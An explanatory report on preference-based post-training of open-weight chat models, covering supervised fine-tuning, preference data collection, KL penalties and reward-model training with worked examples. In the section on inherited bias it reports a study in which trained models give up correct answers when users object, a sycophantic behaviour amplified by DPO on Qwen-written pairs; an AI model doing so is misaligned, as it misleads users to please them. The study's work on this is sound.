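# Training open-weight chat models on preferences: reward models, rejection sampling, PPO and the KL penalty

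## What the pipeline starts from and what it changes

An open-weight chat model is a language model trained for conversation whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). They then post-train it to be an assistant that follows requests and declines dangerous ones. Much of post-training uses human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developer trains the model to write more replies like the ones they chose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

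### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. Given any text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it writes by drawing one token after another. It continues a question as it would any other text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2026), gives the example "What is the capital of France?", to which a base model might add "What is the capital of Germany?" and more such questions. The book also shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained from the same base model,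 named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

So the base model had the fact but lacked the habit of answering and then stopping. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, described the same gap in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might set out theories of gravity and the Big Bang, because it was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

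A bigger base model does not close this gap. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) post-trained GPT-3 models of several sizes, called the results InstructGPT, and had paid labelers compare the outputs. The labelers preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Careful prompting recovers part of the difference. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 given some worked examples before the request 71% of the time. Most of the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

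OpenAI argued in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that post-training "unlocks" abilities the base model already has, since the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach little that was new. This argument is weaker for more recent models. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites an estimate that post-training took 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 and 55% by the end of 2026. In his textbook, Lambert keeps the unlocking view only for lighter recipes, a description that fits the chat models of 2022 and 2023 reasonably well.

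Some base models already answer questions as an assistant would. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions without a chat template, the fixed markup that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Another model then judged whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. They guess that Alibaba had already included question-and-answer text in pretraining. "Base" therefore names a stage of training, and how a model behaves at that stage depends on the data its developer used.

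### What publishing the weights does and does not reveal

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a model as open-weight only if the developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's whole probability distribution for any input. An outsider can then run the model privately, train it further, and calculate the probability it assigns to any reply, whereas a closed chat service usually returns only finished text.

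A model can be called open-weight even if its training data, training code, filtering procedures and licence all fall short of an open-source standard (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 as open-weight, and reserves "fully open source" for releases that include their training data and code, such as Ai2's OLMo and Tülu 3. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) lists the RLHF procedure among the things usually missing from an open-weight release.

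Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both develop open models, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, and Meta's score had fallen 29 points in a year.

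Some post-training data can be recovered from a model's weights. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 with only the markup that opens a user's turn, which is introduced in post-training, and let it continue. Many of the resulting texts closely matched real post-training examples, some word for word. Barbero and colleagues then trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 examples extracted this way. It roughly matched a model trained on the original data on most of eight benchmarks, but did much worse at following precise instructions (0.50 against 0.66). They could confirm the matches only because Ai2 had published the data. The method also recovers only text, so preference labels, reward models and training settings remain unknown unless the developer describes them.

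This report takes Llama 2-Chat as its main case because *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) documents each step of the model's preference training, including the wording of the annotators' choices and the numerical settings. Released recipes have changed since then, as Lambert recounts. DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central in 2025, and in 2026 several developers trained specialist models and merged them into one.

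### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a token after everything that precedes it. This is the pretraining loss with one change. The prompt serves as context but adds nothing to the sum, so the model learns to write answers and gets no practice at writing users' questions.

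Meta started training Llama 2-Chat on public instruction data, but Touvron and colleagues found many of the third-party datasets too uniform and too low in quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of examples and used a much smaller set from paid annotators, who wrote both the prompts and the answers. Results "notably improved", and Meta stopped collecting annotations at 27,540. Training ran for two epochs in batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, with the loss computed only on answer tokens.

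Two passes is modest compared with the sixteen that Ouyang and colleagues made over about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Their loss on held-out answers began to worsen after the first pass, but human ratings kept improving. The SFT loss measures how closely a model reproduces one particular written answer, and a good reply can differ from that answer in almost every word.

In a quality check that shaped the rest of the project, Touvron and colleagues at Meta took 180 examples and compared the annotators' answers by hand with answers sampled from the SFT model. To their surprise, the model's answers were often just as good, so they moved annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. The sample is small, and they don't report how many comparisons the model won or lost.

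Touvron and colleagues offer reasons why comparisons should improve a model more than demonstrations. Annotators differ a lot in how they write, and a model trained on their answers learns to reproduce the whole range, including careless work. The skill of the best annotators also limits the model, since imitation doesn't train it to write better than they do. Judging is easier than writing, so someone who could not have written either of two good poems can still say which is better. Lambert adds that SFT only shows a model what to write, while a comparison also shows it what to avoid. These reasons are plausible and agree with Meta's experience, but Touvron and colleagues did not test them by spending the same budget on demonstrations and on comparisons.

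Preference training still starts from an SFT model, because comparing replies is of little use until the model produces replies worth comparing. The SFT model also usually serves as the fixed reference for measuring how far later training moves the model.

### Policy, reference policy, reward and KL divergence

The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt $x$, it assigns every possible reply $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Training shifts probability from some replies to others.

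The *reward* is a numerical score for how good a reply is. In RLHF it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons. The reward model scores a prompt and reply together, normally with one number for the whole reply. It is used in place of human judgement because people could not rate every reply the policy generates during training.

The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of an earlier model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For InstructGPT it was the SFT model; Touvron and colleagues speak only of "the original policy". The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from this reference:

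$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible replies, A and B, and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

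The KL divergence is in nats, meaning it uses the natural logarithm. It would be zero if the policy had not changed.

The divergence rises more when the policy takes up a reply that the reference policy almost never gives than when it drops one that the reference policy often gives. If the policy gave up B entirely, the divergence would reach only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the reference policy instead gave A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01, and training brought both to 0.5, the divergence would be 1.61 nats.

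Real prompts have far too many possible replies to sum over, so in practice a developer samples replies from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In the first example, a sample of A contributes 0.588 and a sample of B contributes −1.609. A single draw can therefore be negative, but the average over many draws approaches 0.368.

Liu and colleagues give a reason to limit this distance. The reward model learns from replies that the reference policy wrote, so its scores are less reliable for replies unlike those. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, scaled by a coefficient, beta.

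### The loop

The three-stage form of this training comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, trained a reward model on labelers' rankings of its outputs, and then improved the fine-tuned model against that reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. They used about 13,000 prompts for the first stage, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. Ziegler and colleagues had already applied the method to continuing text in a given style in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues had applied it to summaries in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a broader range of tasks, taken from customers' requests. OpenAI offered InstructGPT only through its own service and did not release the weights.

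Ouyang and colleagues noted that the second and third stages can repeat, though most of their comparisons came from SFT models. Meta made the repetition central and took Llama 2-Chat through five successive RLHF versions. After SFT, the work runs in a loop:

1. The developer samples two or more replies to each prompt from the current policy, often alongside an earlier or variant model.
2. Annotators compare the replies and mark the better one.
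3. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, so that preferred replies score higher than rejected ones. Meta fitted two, one for helpfulness and one for safety.
4. The developer improves the policy against the reward, either by fine-tuning it on its own highest-scoring replies (rejection sampling) or by PPO with a KL penalty.
5. The developer measures the new policy. Meta looked first at reward scores, which are cheap, and kept human evaluation for major versions.
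6. The new policy takes the place of the old one, and sampling starts again.

Returning to step 1 adds data and also helps keep the reward model accurate as the policy's replies improve. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on replies unlike those it learned from. Comparisons between clumsy early replies are little help in judging which of two fluent later ones is better. Meta therefore had its annotators work in weekly batches and gathered new comparisons with the latest Llama 2-Chat before each new round of tuning.

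## Collecting preference comparisons

A preference pair is a prompt with two replies and a label saying which reply is better. For Llama 2-Chat, people wrote the prompts and chose between the replies. For DeepSeek-R1, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, other language models produced the preference labels, which is much cheaper but introduces different kinds of errors.

### The Llama 2-Chat protocol

Touvron and colleagues describe the same steps for every comparison:

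1. The annotator wrote a prompt.
2. Two variants of the model each generated a reply. Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random.
3. The annotator picked the better reply according to written criteria. There was no option to call a tie.
4. The annotator graded the chosen reply as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

Using different model variants and temperatures makes the two replies less alike, which gives the annotator something to choose between. Meta preferred a two-way choice to other schemes mainly because it brought in a wider range of prompts. The lowest grade partly substitutes for a tie, since it lets annotators mark forced choices between equally good replies, which are close to random. Meta later used the grades in the reward model's loss.

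Annotators for Llama 2-Chat had to pass four tests before they could start. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions, mostly on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third, they graded and ranked replies in 31 questions that Meta's team had already answered, and had to agree with the team on more than 26. The fourth tested how well they wrote replies. This selection should make the labels more consistent, but it also means the preferences came from people who already shared Meta's idea of a good reply.

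### Separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety

A reply can be both helpful and unsafe. Touvron and colleagues give the example of detailed bomb-making instructions, which fulfil the user's request. Annotators asked to pick the better reply overall would probably differ in how they weighed safety against helpfulness, so Meta collected separate comparisons for each. For helpfulness, annotators compared how well two replies met the request. For safety, they wrote adversarial prompts, meant to provoke a harmful reply, and chose the safer of two replies. Each adversarial prompt combined a topic, such as crime, self-harm or unqualified medical advice, with a style of attack, such as a false premise, a misspelling or role play.

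In the safety set, annotators also marked whether the replies were safe. The chosen reply was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. When both were unsafe, the annotator picked the less harmful one. The safety labels are worth collecting because the comparison alone would not show that the chosen reply was also unsafe.

Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe reply over a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer reply. Many of these choices were probably mistakes, since the guidelines asked for the safest reply. But some may have been deliberate, for instance where the safe reply was a useless refusal and the other gave good advice without a disclaimer. By dropping all these pairs, Meta treated the safer reply as always better and removed the examples that could have shown where people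 disagree. Touvron and colleagues don't report how many pairs they dropped.

### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and they became faster with practice. The last three batches make up 45% of the total. Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, which Meta also used, contain about 166,000 comparisons. Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns, and the average reply grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move to harder ones.

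Meta drew replies from the newest Llama 2-Chat to keep the reward model accurate, but this made later comparisons harder to label. Over the batches, the share graded "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, while the share graded "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good replies, and they found that annotators agreed less often when the replies were similar. Because the batches also grew, Meta gathered much of its data when individual labels were least certain.

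On-policy data consists of replies drawn from the current version of the model being trained. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested how much it helps in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained each model either on its own replies or on replies from other models, and used the same preference model to label both sets. They then measured how often the model's answers beat reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, after correcting for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own replies and 3.1 from the others. Zephyr-7B, which had only been through SFT, gained less from its own replies (5.6 points) than from the others (12.7). Phi-2, a smaller model, got slightly worse when trained on its own replies.

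Zephyr gained more from its own replies in a second round, after training on the others (12.5 points against 3.0). Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied replies from elsewhere and later does better with its own. Meta followed roughly this order, starting its reward models on public comparisons while it was still collecting its own. However, Meta refreshed its data to keep the reward model accurate, which an experiment with DPO doesn't test directly.

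### Language models as annotators

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness dataset of 66,000 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, rather than by people. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times. DeepSeek randomly assigned the two replies to positions A and B because a model may favour a reply for its position. It averaged the four judgements and kept a pair only if the difference in score exceeded 1. It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected replies similar across the dataset. For safety, it used single replies labeled safe or unsafe.

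DeepSeek thus discarded the near-ties that Meta had kept and graded. The remaining labels should be more reliable, but the reward model is not trained to compare responses of similar quality, and a well-trained policy will produce many of these.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a more elaborate procedure. Ai2 sampled four replies to each prompt from a pool of models, and GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 labelled the reply with the highest average rating "chosen" and a random reply with a lower average "rejected". For some prompts, one reply came from Tülu 3's own SFT model. Adding these on-policy pairs improved the average benchmark score over a dataset with only other models' replies. Of the 354,192 pairs collected, Ai2 used 271,409 to train the 8B model and 334,302 to train the 70B model. The choice of judge made little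 difference, as models trained on labels from five different judges had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

About 20,000 of the Tülu 3 pairs needed no rating. Ai2 took a prompt with several constraints, had GPT-4o relax one of them, and generated a reply to the altered prompt. That reply breaks a constraint of the original prompt, so it could serve as the rejected reply in the pair.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes building preference pairs without comparing replies. For each of 200,000 prompts, Ai2 used a reply from Qwen3 32B as the chosen one and a reply from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one. This method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the difference between the replies matters more than the quality of either. As evidence, Ai2 found that further SFT on the larger model's replies reduced Olmo 3 Think's performance, while training on the same replies paired with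 bad ones improved it.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, Ai2 combined such pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1, for a total of 259,922. Ai2 first produced the judged pairs by updating its earlier procedure with a better judge and newer models, but the average score was no better than with its old data (55.4 against 55.5). Ai2 suspected that nearly all the replies were now good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Meta's annotators had the same problem with near-ties. Ai2 then made sure that every set of replies included some from weak models and used the worst reply as the rejected one, and the average rose to 57.4.

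### Agreement and cost

Touvron and colleagues give no agreement rate for their preference labels, which is not unusual. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which had no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

Measured agreement varies a lot. *TaP* (2025) reports a check on 300 prompts, each with replies from two different models. Human annotators agreed with each other almost 80% of the time. People and models agreed about as often, and in one case 90% of the time. Models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but that doesn't mean they were right, since they may share biases. In 2023, GPT-4 matched Meta's annotators on only 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 was an older judge, but Meta's test pairs also included many near-ties, and an agreement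 rate means little unless we know how different the replies were.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that models agreed with people more often when the models scored each reply separately than when they had to pick one of two.

People and models can also label comparisons together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked several labeling methods against human-verified labels and reports two agreement figures for each. A model alone reached 75% and 63%, and people without model tools reached 81% and 76%. A model guided by human curation reached 87% and 77%, and adding similar, already labeled examples raised this to 93% and 84%. On this evidence, people are more useful guiding and checking a model than labeling every pair themselves.

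A more basic objection is that a label may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have no settled view on complex, value-laden questions, and that developers hide this when they filter out contested pairs or give them less weight. If so, methods that estimate each annotator's reliability and infer a "true" label, such as the one in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), will help with careless mistakes but not with questions that have no true label.

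Direct figures on the cost of preference labels are scarce. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) put the cost of a simpler task, spotting hate speech in TikTok comments, at $0.083 per human label and about $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label. At the study's pay of £9 an hour, $0.083 buys less than half a minute of work. Meta's annotators had to write a prompt and read two replies of about 230 tokens each, so their labels must have cost several times more. A model's preference labels also cost more than $0.001 if the model reads long replies four times, but they are probably still much cheaper than human labels.

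### Bias inherited from the models

When one model writes all the chosen replies, the model trained on them can pick up its flaws as well as its strengths. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one such flaw, abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. They told Olmo 3 7B that its correct answers were wrong. It abandoned them 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

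Qwen3 32B, which had written many of the chosen replies, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on the Qwen pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and replies, so the difference must come from which model's replies the training favoured.

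Reading the data would not have revealed the problem, because only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1, with replies from 23 models, raised the rate of wrongly giving in less than half as much as the full dataset did. Tülu 3 8B became slightly less likely to give in after training on judged pairs from many models, but its rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced those pairs with Qwen pairs.

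*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that models trained on pairs from one strong and one weak Qwen model underperformed on benchmarks. Using several models to generate the preferred replies and several to generate the rejected ones makes it harder for the trained model to tell the two apart by irrelevant features of style.

### Signs of bad data

Anyone with a preference dataset can run most of these checks before training:

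- Count how often the longer reply wins, and by how much. In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, the chosen reply was more than 500 tokens longer in about a fifth of pairs. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens for chat and multi-turn pairs.
- Show the judge a sample of pairs a second time with the replies swapped. If many choices change, the judge is responding to position.
- Have at least two people label the same few hundred pairs, and report agreement separately for clear and close ones. Disagreement on close pairs is normal, but if people also disagree on clear ones, the guidelines need work.
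- Track the share of near-ties from batch to batch. It should rise as the model improves. If it rises while the model stands still, the two replies may be too alike or the annotators may be losing interest.
- Count the distinct prompts as well as the pairs. Ai2 expanded one dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining replies to the same prompts, and the average score hardly changed.
- Record which model, and which version of it, wrote each reply. If one model wrote most of the chosen replies, test that model for unwanted habits, because the pairs themselves may look harmless.
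- Count contradictory labels, such as an unsafe reply chosen over a safe one, and read some of them before deleting any.

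## Training and testing a reward model

A preference pair records which of two replies was preferred, but the later stages of RLHF need a score for each individual reply, which the reward model supplies. Developers usually train this model with a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to a loss

Bradley and Terry assume that each competitor has a positive strength, and that its chance of winning equals its share of the two strengths added together. Here the competitors are replies to one prompt. If a reply has the score $s$, its strength is $e^{s}$, which is positive whatever the score. The probability that the chosen reply $c$ beats the rejected reply $r$ is then

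$$P(c \text{ beats } r) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + e^{s_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_c - s_r)}} = \sigma(s_c - s_r),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wide lead gives a probability close to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

$$L = -\ln \sigma(s_c - s_r).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

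Suppose the reward model gives the chosen reply 1.2 and the rejected reply 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.690, and the loss is 0.371. If the annotator had picked the other reply, the loss would have been 1.171. The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator didn't make, here 0.310, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly and confidently hardly changes the model.

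The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. The training data would also allow adding a different constant for each prompt, so the loss doesn't guarantee that a reply scoring 2 on one prompt is better than a reply scoring 1 on another. Meta's scores were still fairly comparable across prompts. Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate replies from 1 to 7, and the average reward rose with the ratings.

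The formula also puts all replies to a prompt on one scale, so it can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When annotators disagree, the scores are a compromise between their preferences.

### The scalar head and the starting checkpoint

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Its last layer, the head, turns that state into a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens for Llama 2). To make a reward model, Meta replaced this head with one that outputs a single number and kept the rest of the architecture. The new head usually takes the hidden state at the final token as input, because the model has processed the whole prompt and reply only at that point. The reward model needs pairs of replies during training, but afterwards it can score a single reply.

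Meta initialized its reward models from chat checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. If the reward model lacks a fact that the policy has learned, it can't distinguish a correct statement from a fluent but false one, and it may score the false one higher.

Later experiments also show that the starting checkpoint matters. For *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, Ai2 trained reward models from several checkpoints on the same preference data. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct judged mathematics better than models ten times their size built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Tülu 3 70B. The choice of preference data had a less clear effect on mathematics.

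Meta trained for one epoch, in batches of 512 pairs, because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. A second epoch would probably have helped the model memorise the almost random labels on near-ties. One epoch isn't a general rule, though. Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best models for two epochs, and a second epoch did not necessarily make a reward model worse for training a policy.

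### Adding a margin

The basic loss treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Touvron and colleagues therefore used the annotators' grades to set a margin $m$:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(s_c - s_r - m).$$

The scores 1.2 and 0.4 differ by 0.8, which is less than a margin of 1. Subtracting the margin leaves −0.2, which raises the loss from 0.371 to 0.798. The size of the gradient that pushes the scores apart rises from 0.31 to 0.55.

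Meta compared two sets of margins with the plain loss on its helpfulness test pairs. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, for ratings from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". The large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the same ratings. The table gives accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the annotator's choice higher.

| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
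|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Adding a margin improves accuracy on clear pairs, but the overall gain is small, and the large margin made the model slightly worse on near-ties. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of its 14 batches. Even if all 14,000 pairs were used for testing, each average would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, though the differences between the three models are somewhat more reliable because all three were tested on the same pairs.

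The margin also changed how the scores were distributed. Under the plain loss, a score gap of 2 gives a loss of only 0.13. With a margin of 3, the same gap gives a loss of 1.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Touvron and colleagues found that scores split into a high group and a low group, more so with the large margin. They warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes and suggested more work on calibration.

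### What 63% accuracy is worth

Meta's final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of the helpfulness test pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose with the strength of the annotators' preference, from 54.7% on near-ties to 60.9% on pairs graded "slightly better", 67.5% on "better" and 80.7% on "significantly better".

Reward model mistakes on near-ties do little harm, because the two replies are almost equally good. Some are also unavoidable. If annotators would split 55 to 45 on a pair, no model can match a single annotator more than 55% of the time on average. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different replies matters most for improving the policy. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many thousands of prompts, but consistent errors, such as favoring long replies, do not.

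A reward model's accuracy also depends on the test set. The same model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 80.0% on Stanford's collection of Reddit preferences. Meta's own pairs were harder because both replies came from versions of Llama 2-Chat. As more of these pairs became near-ties, a reward model could improve from one month to the next while its accuracy on the newest batch fell.

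This defence is limited because a good policy's replies to a prompt are mostly close in quality, and reward models do little better than chance at ranking such replies. A reward model is most useful early in training, and later for catching the occasional bad reply.

### More data and larger models

Each week Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the comparisons it had collected by then. Larger models were more accurate for the same amount of data. Accuracy was still rising when collection ended, so Touvron and colleagues concluded that more annotation would have raised it further.

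More recent results also suggest that larger reward models score higher, but they show that better data can outweigh size. Ai2's own reward models scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2 with 8 billion parameters and 76.1 with 70 billion. Skywork-Reward-V2, whose developers combined human checking with model labeling, reached 84.1 with 8 billion, the best result Malik and colleagues reported.

Touvron and colleagues also made the stronger claim that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves Llama 2-Chat. Later experiments only partly support this.

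### Reward models that judge in text

A generative reward model keeps the language-model head and gives its judgment as text. The developer gives it the prompt and both replies, with an instruction to answer "A" or "B", and trains it to produce the letter of the preferred reply. Some versions write out their reasoning first. This approach is appealing because it uses the abilities developed in pretraining and instruction tuning, instead of compressing the judgment into a new numerical output.

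In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained scalar and generative reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 400,000 preference pairs. The scalar model was more accurate on test pairs from the same source (69.3% against 66.8%). The generative model scored higher on *RewardBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of prompts with a chosen and a rejected reply (80.0% against 74.1%). The researchers suspect that the scalar model, which learns only to produce a single score, overfits its training data.

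The improved model, GRAM, first learns to write pairs of replies to prompts without any preference labels, then learns to judge replies. It reached 85.1% on RewardBench and 70.4% on the original source. Because of the first stage, GRAM needs few labelled comparisons to adapt to a new task. After fine-tuning on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, it was 75.6% accurate, against 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000.

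GRAM's second stage uses label smoothing, in which the target is not a probability of 1 for the right letter but 0.9, with 0.1 left for the wrong one. If $d$ is the difference between the model's internal scores for the right and wrong letters, and $\epsilon$ the probability left over, the loss becomes

$$L = -\ln \sigma(d) + \epsilon d.$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second penalises large differences, so it works against Meta's margin. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at $d = \ln 9$, about 2.2, and rises beyond that. The formula also shows that the two types of reward model have nearly the same training objective, despite their different outputs.

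Better generalisation on benchmarks has not fully carried over to reinforcement learning. In *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a generative reward model clearly beat a scalar one at ranking replies, but most of the advantage disappeared when each was used to train a policy. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each reply, usually the probability that the judge writes "A" when it compares the reply with a reference. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, that probability tends to collapse towards 0 or 1, so it no longer shows how much better one reply is. RRC instead compares the policy's replies with one another and rewards each for the number of comparisons it wins, or, to save compute, compares each with a few fixed replies. This raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%.

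A judge that reasons in writing before it answers doesn't necessarily train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some trained to reason before choosing between two stories and others to answer at once. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as a proxy for human preferences. The reasoning judges matched its choices more often at every size. But when the judges chose between new pairs of stories during DPO training, those that answered at once produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight settings. Even among reasoning judges, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

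These results need some caution. The two types of judge were also trained differently, and the stand-in for human taste answered without reasoning, which may have favoured judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues showed another model 80 pairs of final stories, it preferred the story from the answer-only side in 42 pairs, about what would be expected by chance. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories from an answer-only run began with the same line.

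Whether reasoning judges beat other reward models on benchmarks seems to depend largely on their size. *Think Twice* (2025) found that reasoning judges with more than 14 billion parameters beat both scalar models and simpler generative ones, while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge did worse than even the weaker scalar models. Some developers now combine reasoning with scalar scoring. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model writes an analysis of the replies, and a copy with a scalar head reads the analysis and scores the replies.

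A scalar reward model still has a practical advantage in a large reinforcement learning run because it scores a reply in one pass without generating text, while a reasoning judge has to generate an argument for every comparison.

### Benchmarks and the trained policy

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, reported separately for clear and close pairs. The test prompts should not appear in training, even with different replies. Testing a generative judge also requires presenting each pair in both orders.

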